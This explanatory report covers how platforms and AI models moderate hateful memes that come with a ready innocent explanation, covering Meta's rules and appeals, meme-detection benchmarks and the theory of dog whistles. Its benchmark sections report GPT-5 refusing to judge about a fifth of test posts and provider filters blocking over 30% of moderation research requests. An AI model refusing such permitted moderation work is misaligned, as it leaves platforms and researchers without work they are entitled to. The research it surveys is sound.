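# Coded hateful memes and innocent explanations in content moderation

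## What a moderator has to decide about a meme

A meme is an image that people copy, alter and pass on, usually with a few words over it. Most memes are jokes. A hateful meme attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform keeps up, and software now does much of it alongside human reviewers. Both software and reviewers have trouble with hateful memes that also have a harmless reading, because the person who posts one can offer that reading as soon as anyone objects.

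A dog whistle is an expression that is harmless to most people but has a second, often hateful meaning for an in-group. *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*, an article in The Conversation by three researchers at American University, discusses the word "globalist". In its original sense, the word means someone who wants policy to serve the whole world and not just one country. Antisemites also use it to disparage Jews, whom they accuse of loyalty to a world order that will tighten Jewish control of banks, governments and media. If someone puts the word over a photograph of a Jewish banker, the meme could well be a comment on trade policy, but an antisemite would give the same explanation.

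### Hateful, offensive, or both

Hate speech has no single definition. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) quotes the definition from UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, which covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. Platforms need a definition that thousands of reviewers can apply consistently. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines "hateful conduct" in its *Hateful conduct* policy as "direct attacks against people – rather than concepts or institutions" on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease.

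The rules cover pictures as well as words and have two tiers. The more severe tier includes comparisons of people to animals or microbes, slurs, Holocaust denial, and the claim that Jews control finance, politics or the media (where "globalist" would fall if read as hateful). The other tier covers calls for exclusion, insults and targeted cursing.

An offensive post can fall outside this definition for different reasons. A cartoon that ridicules a religious doctrine may hurt believers, but it attacks an idea, and Meta removes attacks on ideas only where it judges that they could soon lead to violence, intimidation or discrimination against the people who hold them. An obscene meme about a senator's haircut attacks a person, but not for a protected characteristic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between toxicity, meaning rude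 or unreasonable language in general, and hate speech. They object that researchers have often measured hate speech with a tool built to measure toxicity.

Meta's rules allow cursing at a whole gender after a romantic break-up, and the 2025 version also allows claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Many readers would call that hate speech, but a moderator applying Meta's rules has to leave it up, because the job is only to decide whether a post attacks people in a way the rules forbid.

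A moderator also has to consider why someone posted the meme. Meta allows people to share slurs or someone else's hate speech to condemn it or report on it. It also allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, and satire that mocks the hateful element. For condemnation, reporting and self-reference, the speaker's intention has to be clear: "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content."

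A poster can defend sharing a meme in two ways. The first is to deny that the meme contains an attack, for example by saying that "globalist" just means globalist. The second is to admit that the meme is racist but say it was shared to show how racists talk. A moderator can check the first defence against the picture, the words and common usage. The second depends on the poster's purpose, which the post may not reveal.

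### From upload to appeal

Facebook staff originally reviewed posts one by one after users reported them, as Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes. Software now checks content first and, according to Meta's *Detecting violations*, finds and removes the vast majority of violating content before anyone reports it. It does this partly by recognising copies of known material, which machines do very well. This matters for memes because the same image circulates repeatedly, so a wrong decision about the original can be repeated with every copy.

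For new material, a trained model estimates whether the post breaks a rule. When the model's confidence is low, human reviewers can make the final decision, which is then used to train the next version, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*. Meta has said it has over 15,000 reviewers. Software puts the posts with the greatest potential for harm first in their queue. A person may not look at a reported post, because Meta lets its technology act on the report, or decline to act, when it can analyse the content.

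Meta then applies some mix of what it calls remove, reduce and inform, which mean deleting the post, showing it to fewer people, and adding a warning or context. A poster who disagrees with a removal can appeal for a second review and then turn to the Oversight Board, which describes itself as an independent body of 21 human rights experts (Oversight Board, 2024). Since April 2021, users have also been able to ask the Board to review other people's posts that Meta decided to leave up, as *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram* (Rosen, 2021) announced.

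An innocent explanation is a harmless reading of ambiguous content that the poster, or someone on the poster's side, puts forward. It can get into this process at several points:

- The poster can write it into the caption, before anyone has objected. Everyone who judges the post afterwards gets the picture and the explanation together.
- The poster can give it in an appeal. Meta agreed, after a recommendation from the Board in 2021, to let users state that a post was satire or that they shared hate in order to condemn it, and Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes the feature that resulted. People use it a great deal. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* gives figures for February 2024, when Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals. Eight in ten of those appealing added context, and of these one in three chose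 "it was a joke" and one in five said they meant to raise awareness. That works out at close to 1.9 million claims of joking in one month. Some unknown share of them were true.
- The poster can raise it in a chat. In March, Meta (2026) began rolling out an AI support assistant that shows people why a post came down and what their appeal options are, typically in under five seconds. Meta does not describe the assistant as ruling on appeals. But a chat gives the user room to argue over several turns, which a form with fixed options does not.
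- A reviewer who accepts the harmless reading can repeat it in a comment on the case. If a second reviewer or a model then works from that comment, the poster's own account arrives looking like an independent finding.

### From word lists to written policies

The simplest moderation tool is a list of banned words. Banning "globalist" blocks antisemitic uses of the word but also removes economists' posts. Trained classifiers were the next step. Engineers train a model on a large number of examples that people have labeled, until it can score new posts.

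The best known of these was Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website sent it a short piece of text and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. The score did not account for who was speaking, to whom, or in reply to what. The service also could not process images, so it could assess only the text of a meme.

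Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective. They report that it labelled counterspeech (speech that quotes, mocks or answers hate to oppose it) as hateful and missed implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, and will not help users migrate. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the scores behind a decade of studies. This was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%.

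Many of the proposed successors are guard models, which developers train specifically to label content as allowed or not allowed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined four moderation systems of this kind, and the differences between them are larger than the common label suggests:

- Llama Guard 3, from Meta, works with 14 fixed hazard categories. Its hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". The output is a safe or unsafe verdict and a category.
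- ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a written policy together with the content. It converts the model's relative preference for the answers "Yes" and "No" into a probability that the content violates the policy. Chance and Chang counted anything above 0.5 as a violation. It gives no reasons.
- OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each category, hate and harassment among them, and the decision depends on where someone sets the cut-off.
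- WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, has hate speech in its training categories but no definition of it, and its output doesn't show which category led to a verdict. Its developers designed it mainly for conversations between people and AI models.

The other successor is a general-purpose language model that receives the company's policy and the post together in its prompt and applies the policy to the post. Researchers call this policy-as-prompt. To change a rule, the company edits the policy, whereas a classifier would need new labels and retraining. OpenAI was already advertising GPT-4 for this purpose when Boicel tested it in late 2023 and early 2024. In those tests, which Boicel calls unscientific, GPT-4 gave far more warnings about slurs against Black people than about slurs against Asian people. Boicel also pointed out that the model can't determine whether the person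 typing belongs to the group that the slur insults, a problem that better models wouldn't obviously solve.

It is unclear how much a written policy controls the result. Chance and Chang ran their systems on 300 posts containing slurs, once with a bare task description and once with added definitions of hateful and reclaimed use. Only systems that take their policy through the prompt could be steered, and the definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The general models tested, GPT-4o and three small open ones, are much less capable than those in use in December 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

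The change from word lists to general models matters a lot for innocent explanations. A word list gives the same result whatever the poster adds afterwards, but a general model can take the policy, the meme and the poster's explanation as one input, and any of them can change its answer. This is desirable if the explanation is true.

Meta is quickly moving content review from people to language models. By the middle of 2026 the models had taken over half of its human review requests, and Meta planned to raise that to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, so they may well pick up the reviewers' habits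 about which excuses to accept. In Meta's tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

Neither account settles much about memes. Meta's percentages are averages, and the detailed results it published in March concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta claims a better grasp of subcultures, code words and slang, but its example is a fake sporting-goods shop. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published in October, welcomes the potential benefits of language models but still lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things they struggle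 with.

### Two ways to be wrong

A moderator who must remove a meme or leave it up can reach four outcomes. "Positive" means the moderator judged the meme hateful.

| The meme is | The moderator | Outcome | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | removes it | True positive | The poster, who loses a post that the rules forbid |
| Hateful | leaves it up | False negative | The people it attacks |
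| Harmless | removes it | False positive | The poster, and the audience that would have seen it |
| Harmless | leaves it up | True negative | At most, people who dislike it |

When a moderator misses a hateful meme, the harm can spread beyond the people in the picture. The American University researchers writing in The Conversation point out that coded hate can recruit people who would balk at open hate. They also note that the men accused of several antisemitic attacks in the United States had posted hate speech beforehand, though this doesn't show that removing the posts would have prevented the attacks.

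False positives often affect the people the policy is meant to protect, such as someone who quotes abuse to condemn it. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues say the Board has pressed for years for protection against such removals.

Meta's published error rate is hard to use for judging either wrongful removals or missed hateful posts. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But people post hundreds of billions of items in that time, almost all of which nobody would think of removing, so there could still be hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. The rate doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, and it leaves out hateful posts that stayed up.

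Moderators who believe every innocent explanation will leave hateful memes up whenever the poster supplies one (over-acceptance), while moderators who believe none will label more satire and counterspeech as hateful (over-flagging). A platform can usually reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. The poster knows best what the meme was for but also has the strongest motive to misreport it. When a meme has both a hateful and a harmless reading, the moderator therefore has to decide how much weight to give the poster's claim that the harmless one was intended.

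## How image and text together carry hate, and how well models read it

A person or a model has to notice that a meme has a hateful reading before they can weigh an innocent explanation for it. This is often hard because neither the text nor the image needs to be hateful on its own. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the mild example of the sentence "love the way you smell today" written over a photograph of a skunk. The sentence alone is a compliment and the photograph alone just shows an animal, but together they mean that the person addressed stinks.

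When a meme pairs a compliment about a person's smell with a picture of an animal famous for its stench, the reader has to work out that the compliment is sarcastic. A hateful meme can work the same way, except that it targets a group of people and the reader usually has to supply a stereotype they already know. This helps a poster who wants to deny the attack, because the caption and the picture each seem harmless on their own.

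A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. It cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and processes them all as one sequence. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) counts 576 squares and about 180 pieces of text for one meme with its instructions. The model's last layer then gives a probability to every word that could come next. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the verdict is the label the model writes, "hateful" or "benign". This process doesn't force the model to combine picture and words, so a model can do well in tests while ignoring the picture if the words alone usually reveal the answer.

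### The 2020 challenge

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI built their challenge to block that shortcut. For each hateful meme, they looked for benign confounders, minimal changes to the picture or text that make the meme harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the compliment sincere, while keeping the skunk and changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a remark about skunks. A model that reads only the caption has to classify the skunk and rose versions the same way, so it gets one of them wrong.

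The team started from more than a million images in public Facebook groups in the United States. They removed memes with slurs, because a slur can be recognized as hateful without the picture, and rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photographs. Three trained annotators rated each new meme. Specialists settled serious disagreements, and the team dropped any meme on which the specialists also disagreed. This produced 10,000 memes, each of which took an average of 27 minutes of work. Half of the test memes are hateful. Most of those need both picture and text to be hateful, and most of the harmless half are confounders.

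The best model in the first version of the paper got 64.7% of the test memes right, where guessing would get 50%. Trained annotators who had not set the original labels got 84.7%, which measures how often one group of trained people agrees with another. A model that scored 95% would probably have learned the habits of the original annotators.

Facebook then ran a public competition, which drew over 3,000 entrants. VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving* reported accuracies of 83.4% to 85.8% at the top of the leaderboard, which is about human level. But DrivenData, which hosted the competition, reported that the top five entries were 70–75% accurate on a fresh set of memes. Entrants may have tuned their systems to the public memes. VentureBeat may also have mistaken AUC for accuracy. The competition ranked entries by AUC, the chance that a system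 rates a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, and the winners' AUC was 0.79 to 0.84, close to the accuracies VentureBeat reported.

Six years later, the best trained systems are close to the human figure. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% for a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), after training for the task. On 1,000 test memes, that is 12 fewer correct answers than people gave, a gap small enough to be chance. Before the training, the model scored 63.4%, slightly below the best model in Kiela and colleagues' paper and well below the competition's winners. General models not trained for the task fall in between, such as GPT-5-mini (2025), which scored 74.2% in Bhaskar and colleagues' test.

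The trained systems learned from thousands of memes in the same collection as the test memes. One team made the whole collection under Facebook's 2020 rules, which Meta has since loosened. A score near 84% therefore shows that a model can learn that team's labels for one kind of meme, but not how well it would do on memes made by other people.

### Labelling the parts and the whole

The 2020 labels apply to whole memes, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread a part or the combination. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, label the text, the image and the pair separately in a set of 5,569 posts called H-VLI. With 0 for harmless and 1 for hateful, three labels give eight patterns:

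| Text | Image | Together | Share of posts | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.9% | Easy | Nothing is hateful |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12.0% | Easy | The text is hateful and stays so |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.5% | Easy | The image is hateful and stays so |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.1% | Easy | Both are hateful |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% | Normal | The image makes hateful text harmless |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | Normal | The text makes a hateful image harmless |
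| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.2% | Hard | Hate emerges from two harmless parts |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.7% | Hard | Two hateful parts become satire |

The skunk meme fits the 0,0 to 1 pattern, though it is only rude. The H-VLI posts of this type use puns and metaphors to connect the picture to a stereotype. A model can describe the image and text correctly and still fail to identify what they mean together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the small open model Qwen2-7B gave a perfect literal description of a meme about a family trip but failed to detect its cruel irony. Sun and colleagues show GPT-4o (2024) misinterpreting a sexist meme as a complaint about a household appliance because it didn't recognize the slang.

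The 1,1 to 0 pattern requires the opposite skill. One H-VLI post contains a racial slur, and its picture also counts as hateful when judged alone. But the post complains about Black people who let friends of other races use the slur, and the annotators judged it harmless. To classify it correctly, a model has to identify whom the post is mocking and give that more weight than the slur.

The "normal" patterns need a smaller correction. One caption uses the word "dyke", which is a slur for lesbians and also means a sea wall. The caption is an insult on its own, but H-VLI counts it as harmless when paired with its picture.

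A simple rule makes the scores easier to read. Suppose a program calls a post hateful whenever either part is hateful. It gets every easy post right and every normal and hard post wrong, because those are exactly the posts where adding up the parts fails. Sun and colleagues gave several models a plain choice between hateful and not hateful, with these accuracies:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
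|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the parts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94.7% | 39.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 91.1% | 61.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (2025) | 94.3% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 94.9% | 31.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 93.6% | 50.7% | 24.8% |
| BERT, text only, trained on H-VLI | 73.3% | 85.5% | 39.6% |

Every normal post is harmless, so every mistake at that level is over-flagging. GPT-4o flagged about 60% of these posts and GPT-5-mini 68%.

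The hard level mixes roughly 100 hateful posts with 70 harmless ones, so a program that always answered "hateful" would be right about 60% of the time. GPT-4o did hardly better than that. GPT-5-mini got 21 of the 169 hard posts right, far worse than always giving either answer. It missed more than three-quarters of the emerging hate and flagged at least two-thirds of the satire, which is close to what would happen if it judged the image and text separately and added up the results.

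These figures depend heavily on the question asked. When Sun and colleagues asked for the type of hate (racist, sexist and so on, or none), GPT-5's accuracy on the hard posts rose from 24.8% to 69.2% and GPT-5-mini's from 12.4% to 49.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Naming the type should be harder, since there are six possible answers, but perhaps a list of types prompts the model to look for each one. Sun and colleagues report single runs for most results, so some of the change could be noise, but GPT-5's gain of over 40 points is hard to attribute to chance.

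GPT-5 also refused to judge 22% of the posts, which its scores exclude. In the task with six answers, it refused about two-thirds of the posts in which hateful parts become satire and about a third of those in which hate emerges. On a platform, someone would still have to judge those posts.

H-VLI also has weaknesses. People labelled only the combination of picture and text, while AI models labelled each part separately. AI models also wrote most of the captions for the normal and hard posts, because real posts of these kinds were scarce, and the wording of such captions can reveal the correct label. After training on H-VLI, BERT, an old language model that never saw the pictures, got 85.5% of the normal posts right, although the picture is supposed to matter there. The 2020 challenge used confounders to prevent this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the best score on the hard posts, was also one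 of the two models that wrote captions.

One part of the construction bears directly on innocent explanations. For some posts with a hateful picture, the team told a model to write a caption giving "a harmless or alternative explanation for the hateful image content", and set the correct answer to "not hateful". Human annotators had to agree before a post went in, so these explanations at least convinced people. But a model earns the point by accepting the explanation, and these posts include no matching set in which the poster's explanation is false. A high score on them could come from good judgment or from gullibility. (The paper also proposes a method in which models argue as prosecutor and defender.)

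### The same meme about ten groups

In older collections, memes about different groups also use different kinds of joke. If a model does worse on memes about Muslims than on memes about women, nobody can tell whether the group or the type of joke is responsible. To separate the two, FBHM, published by Bhaskar and colleagues in May 2026, starts from 500 base memes and makes ten versions of each, changing only the group: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people.

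The base memes cover 25 rhetorical functions, or ways a meme makes its point. These functions include disguised text, visual metaphor, sarcasm and harmless memes that resemble hateful ones. Of the 5,000 memes, 4,500 are for testing, and 3,000 of those are hateful.

That imbalance makes accuracy misleading. A program that answers "hateful" every time, without looking at anything, is right 66.7% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. For each class, precision P is the share of the memes a model put in the class that belong there, and recall R is the share of the memes belonging to the class that the model found. The class's F1 is

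F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is low if either P or R is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, usually multiplied by 100. For the program that always answers "hateful":

- In the hateful class, P is 0.667 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.8.
- In the harmless class, the program finds nothing, so F1 is 0.
- The average is 0.4, or 40 macro-F1.

Pixtral (2024), a small open model from the French company Mistral, scored 65.4% accuracy and 41.5 macro-F1, almost what a program would get by always answering "hateful".

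GPT-5-mini had 73.6 macro-F1 on the 2020 challenge and 50.2 on FBHM. Tossing a coin for each meme would give 48.6. Because the class sizes are fixed, accuracy and macro-F1 together also determine how many memes of each class a model flagged, assuming that it answered every time. The last two columns of this table come from that calculation:

| Model on FBHM | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
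|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hateful" | 66.7% | 40.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 48.6 | 50% | 50% |
| Pixtral 12B (2024) | 65.4% | 41.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 54.8% | 46.0 | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 56.6% | 52.4 | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 58.4% | 50.2 | 74% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, steered | 76.1% | 72.8 | 83% | 38% |

GPT-5-mini flagged harmless memes as often as hateful ones, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart. Qwen3-VL flagged harmless memes more often than hateful ones. Training on the 2020 challenge raised Qwen3-VL's macro-F1 on the old test from 68.3 to 74.1 but left its score on FBHM at 45.5.

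The models especially often missed hateful memes that disguise their text, phrase an attack as its opposite, or present contempt as sympathy. The harmless memes they flagged were mostly counterspeech, ironic praise of a group, and text in odd lettering that mentions a group. The main failures were the same in Qwen3-VL, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. In most of these failures, the model seems to react to the surface of the text, missing hate written in a friendly tone and flagging harmless memes where a group's name appears next to the word "hate".

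Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models exploit quirks of the older datasets and don't really reason about memes. The drop in scores fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because they designed FBHM around structures that models were already known to mishandle, with hateful memes that look kind and kind memes that look hateful. A model could score near chance on FBHM and still do decently on an ordinary feed, where most posts are neither. But FBHM is probably the more relevant test for memes with a ready innocent explanation, since their surface is misleading too.

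### What steering recovered

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to fix the problem without retraining the model. A language model works in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Bhaskar and colleagues add a correction to the activations at every layer:

new activations = old activations + c × α × v.

Here v and α are a list of numbers and a strength, both learned for that layer, and c is an overall strength that the team sets afterwards. The team learned v and α from the 500 FBHM memes outside the test set, without changing the model's own weights. The training pushes the model's first word towards both the correct label and the answer that the unchanged model gives after seeing 32 labelled examples.

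Steering raised Qwen3-VL's macro-F1 from 46.0 to 72.8. Putting 32 examples in the prompt reached only 48.7, and a standard light form of retraining on the same 500 memes reached 46.6. Most of the gain came from wrongly flagging fewer harmless memes. Accuracy on the group of functions covering harmless contrasts and counterspeech rose from 25% to 66%. Irony and sarcasm remained the weakest group for the steered Qwen models, with a best accuracy of about 68%.

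Other models gained less. Pixtral rose to 58.1 and InternVL3.5 (2025) only to 52.5, though Pixtral reached 71.6 when it had already been trained on misogynistic memes. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-5.

The 500 steering memes come from the same authors as the test memes and use the same 25 functions, so a model steered with them may have learned the authors' conventions along with something more general. Qwen3-VL gained 27 points on FBHM but less than two on the 2020 challenge, which suggests that it mostly learned patterns specific to FBHM. Pixtral gained about ten points on the 2020 challenge as well, so it learned something that applies beyond FBHM.

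The team also covered parts of 200 memes to see which parts the best steered model relied on. When the model had correctly called a meme hateful, covering any single part left the answer unchanged in 84% of cases. For hateful memes it had missed, the answer stayed the same in only 34%. In 54% of these missed memes, covering some of the text corrected the answer, and so did covering some of the picture. Bhaskar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model combines picture and text but gives the friendly framing too much weight. A simpler explanation is that its "not hateful" answers change easily in general, since covering a part also overturned more than half of the correct ones.

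All of these results depend on the judgment of four researchers, who designed the functions, chose the 500 templates, and made and labelled the memes. Two experts independently labelled the base memes and agreed well (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A separate evaluator later accepted 188 of 200 labels. These checks support the labels, but they don't show that the memes are typical of what people post.

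Exchanging the group can also change how hateful a meme is, because a stereotype may have a history with one group that it lacks with another. A joke that is vicious about Jews may be merely odd about men. The researchers again relied on their own judgment when they chose templates they thought would work for all their intended targets. The 4,500 test memes, all in English, are 450 designs in ten versions each, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,500 separate designs would.

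### Training models to explain first

If models fail to combine a meme's image and text into one meaning, it seems sensible to make them write out that meaning before classifying the meme, as explain-then-detect methods do. The explanation would also help moderators, because the label "hateful" alone doesn't identify which group the meme attacks or how.

For several years, training models to explain a meme before classifying it made detection worse. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 2020 challenge. Training on labels alone gave a macro-F1 of 75.0, while three standard methods of training it to explain first gave 73.6 to 74.5. The gap was larger on a collection of misogynistic memes, where training on labels alone gave 78.1 and the best explain-first method gave 76.8. Xu and colleagues also found a drop on the 2020 challenge, from 75.2 with direct training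 to 70.9 with explaining first.

The two teams offer different reasons. Mei, Sun and colleagues observe that the explanations often name the wrong target or type of attack, and the verdict is then wrong too. They add that a yes-or-no reward gives a model too little information to learn to reason. Xu and colleagues think learning to explain and learning to judge interfere with each other when a model does both at once.

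ExPO-HM copies the way companies train human moderators. The model first studies a policy manual with descriptions of attack types and targets. It then practises by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries answers and gets rewards for good ones. It starts with detailed categories and only later adds yes-or-no verdicts. A further reward depends on how certain the verdict is once the explanation is on the page. The measure is entropy,

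H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the possible answers with their probabilities p. A verdict at 50–50 has an entropy of 0.69, and one at 98–2 has about 0.10. The model gets the full bonus for a correct verdict below 0.1 and a penalty for a wrong one below 0.1.

Each step raised macro-F1, from 74.5 to 75.8 with the manual, 78.4 with the ordered practice and 81.1 with the certainty reward. The model also got better at naming the type of attack, rising from 61.2 to 75.6 on a related score. Its explanations improved less. Human raters put their helpfulness at 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, up from 1.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

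The certainty reward was also supposed to lower the model's confidence when it is wrong, which worked only partly. Average entropy was higher for wrong verdicts (0.048) than for correct ones (0.019). But a verdict with 99% probability has an entropy of 0.056, so even the wrong verdicts were, on average, extremely confident. Meta's process sends posts to people when the model's confidence is low, so most of this model's mistakes would probably not reach them.

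Explaining first also scores only slightly higher than looking up similar memes with known labels. RA-HMD, by Mei, Chen and colleagues, combines a trained vision-language model with this kind of retrieval and gets 80.2 macro-F1 on the 2020 challenge, less than a point below ExPO-HM. They report in their summary that it also holds up better than ordinary training on other datasets and against deliberate attempts to fool it. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on models that reason before they answer, and gained about 1% in accuracy and 3% in explanation quality (*Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?*, 2026).

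The highest score, Xu and colleagues' 83.4 macro-F1, comes from separating the two tasks. Their method, ProKDA, has three stages:

1. An AI pipeline looks up background on each training meme in Wikipedia and writes down what the text conveys, what the picture conveys and what they express together. The model learns from these notes.
2. The model learns to give a short verdict without an explanation.
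3. It practises on the training memes about which it is still unsure.

The background notes improve accuracy, which falls from 83.5% to 80.4% without the first stage. This fits the failures on emerging hate, where models often lack the relevant slang or history. But the pipeline has the correct label when it writes its notes, so the model learns to justify a verdict already reached. A fluent explanation from such a model is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

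These gains all come from training on thousands of labelled memes. Platforms are moving towards general models that are given the policy in the prompt, and scores from models without this training are a better guide for these. The newest general models in these tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, were more than a year old by December 2026, and later models may well do better. Although *Beyond Accuracy* came out in August 2026, it covers small and older models. With no examples in the prompt, the best of them, GPT-4o-mini (2024), found 51% of the hateful memes, and Claude 3 Haiku (2024) found 37%.

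Refusals are one reason newer closed models are missing from some studies. Mei, Sun and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company's servers blocked over 30% of their requests, and Xu and colleagues excluded closed models because of the same concern. A platform that relies on a closed model could face the same problem unless the provider relaxes the filter for moderation work.

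## Dog whistles and how models handle them

A model can miss hate because it doesn't know a word's second meaning, as GPT-4o did with the slang in a sexist meme. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a test of models on French posts, gives another example. In some online subcultures, people write the name of a European nationality when they mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini (2024) took one such post literally and summarised it as a comparison of prices. According to the paper, a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

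### What counts as a dog whistle

The most exact definition of a dog whistle comes from the linguist Kimberly Witten, and Saul (2018) quotes it with approval in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*. Witten defines a dog whistle as a speech act that the speaker designs to have two plausible interpretations, one of which is a coded message for part of the audience that the speaker conceals from everyone else.

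This definition separates dog whistles from several things that resemble them:

- A euphemism replaces an unpleasant word with a milder one, such as "passed away" for "died". The speaker expects everyone to understand it.
- A slur insults its target openly, so the speaker has no harmless reading to fall back on.
- An insinuation leaves the audience to work out something unsaid, as when a job reference praises only the applicant's handwriting. Anyone who thinks about it can get there, whereas the audience for a dog whistle has to know the code already.
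- An in-joke also depends on knowledge that only some people have, but the teller usually has nothing to lose if outsiders get it.

The borders between dog whistles, in-jokes and insinuation aren't sharp. Witten would count some in-jokes as dog whistles, and Saul gives the example of a Bugs Bunny cartoon that refers to *Last Tango in Paris* for the benefit of parents. George W. Bush's remarks against the Dred Scott decision come close to insinuation. In that 1857 case, the US Supreme Court held that no Black person could be a citizen. Since almost everyone opposes the decision, a listener might wonder why Bush bothered to criticize it. Opponents of abortion often mention it together with *Roe v. Wade*, so they could conclude that he wanted *Roe* overturned. Most other people were puzzled.

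Pictures can also be dog whistles. Saul's article *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) describes Austrian Nazis who post photographs of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite food, on his birthday. An Austrian policeman received a prison sentence for doing this. The code depends on the date, so a model given only the picture will correctly identify the dumplings but miss the reference to Hitler.

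### Coded messages and unnoticed effects

Saul distinguishes overt from covert dog whistles. An overt dog whistle is hidden from most listeners, but its intended audience recognises the message. In his 2003 State of the Union speech, for example, Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people. Most listeners heard a cliché, while fundamentalist Christians knew the phrase as a reference to the power of Christ. They may have translated it that way, or they may simply have noticed that Bush was using their language. Members of the in-group disagree about this, and some Christians told Saul that the translated version would be heresy.

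A covert dog whistle works on people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is a 1988 campaign advertisement for George H. W. Bush about Willie Horton, a convict who committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. Saul cites the political psychologist Tali Mendelberg, who found that racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of the advertisement. This link began to weaken once Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. In Mendelberg's experiments, racial resentment predicted people's policy preferences after they saw an implicitly racial advertisement, but not after they saw an explicitly racial one.

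Bush's opponent also recovered in the polls after Jackson spoke, though Saul concedes that the polls alone don't show that the advertisement or race was responsible. The data on individual voters are better evidence.

In the Oxford University Press article, Saul later gave the two types clearer names, "overt code" and "covert effect". The difference matters for automated moderation because an overt code has a hidden meaning that someone can look up in a glossary. A glossary wouldn't help with the Horton advertisement, which had no hidden meaning of that kind. It put harmless-looking words beside a photograph and relied on a stereotype that viewers already held, as many hateful memes do.

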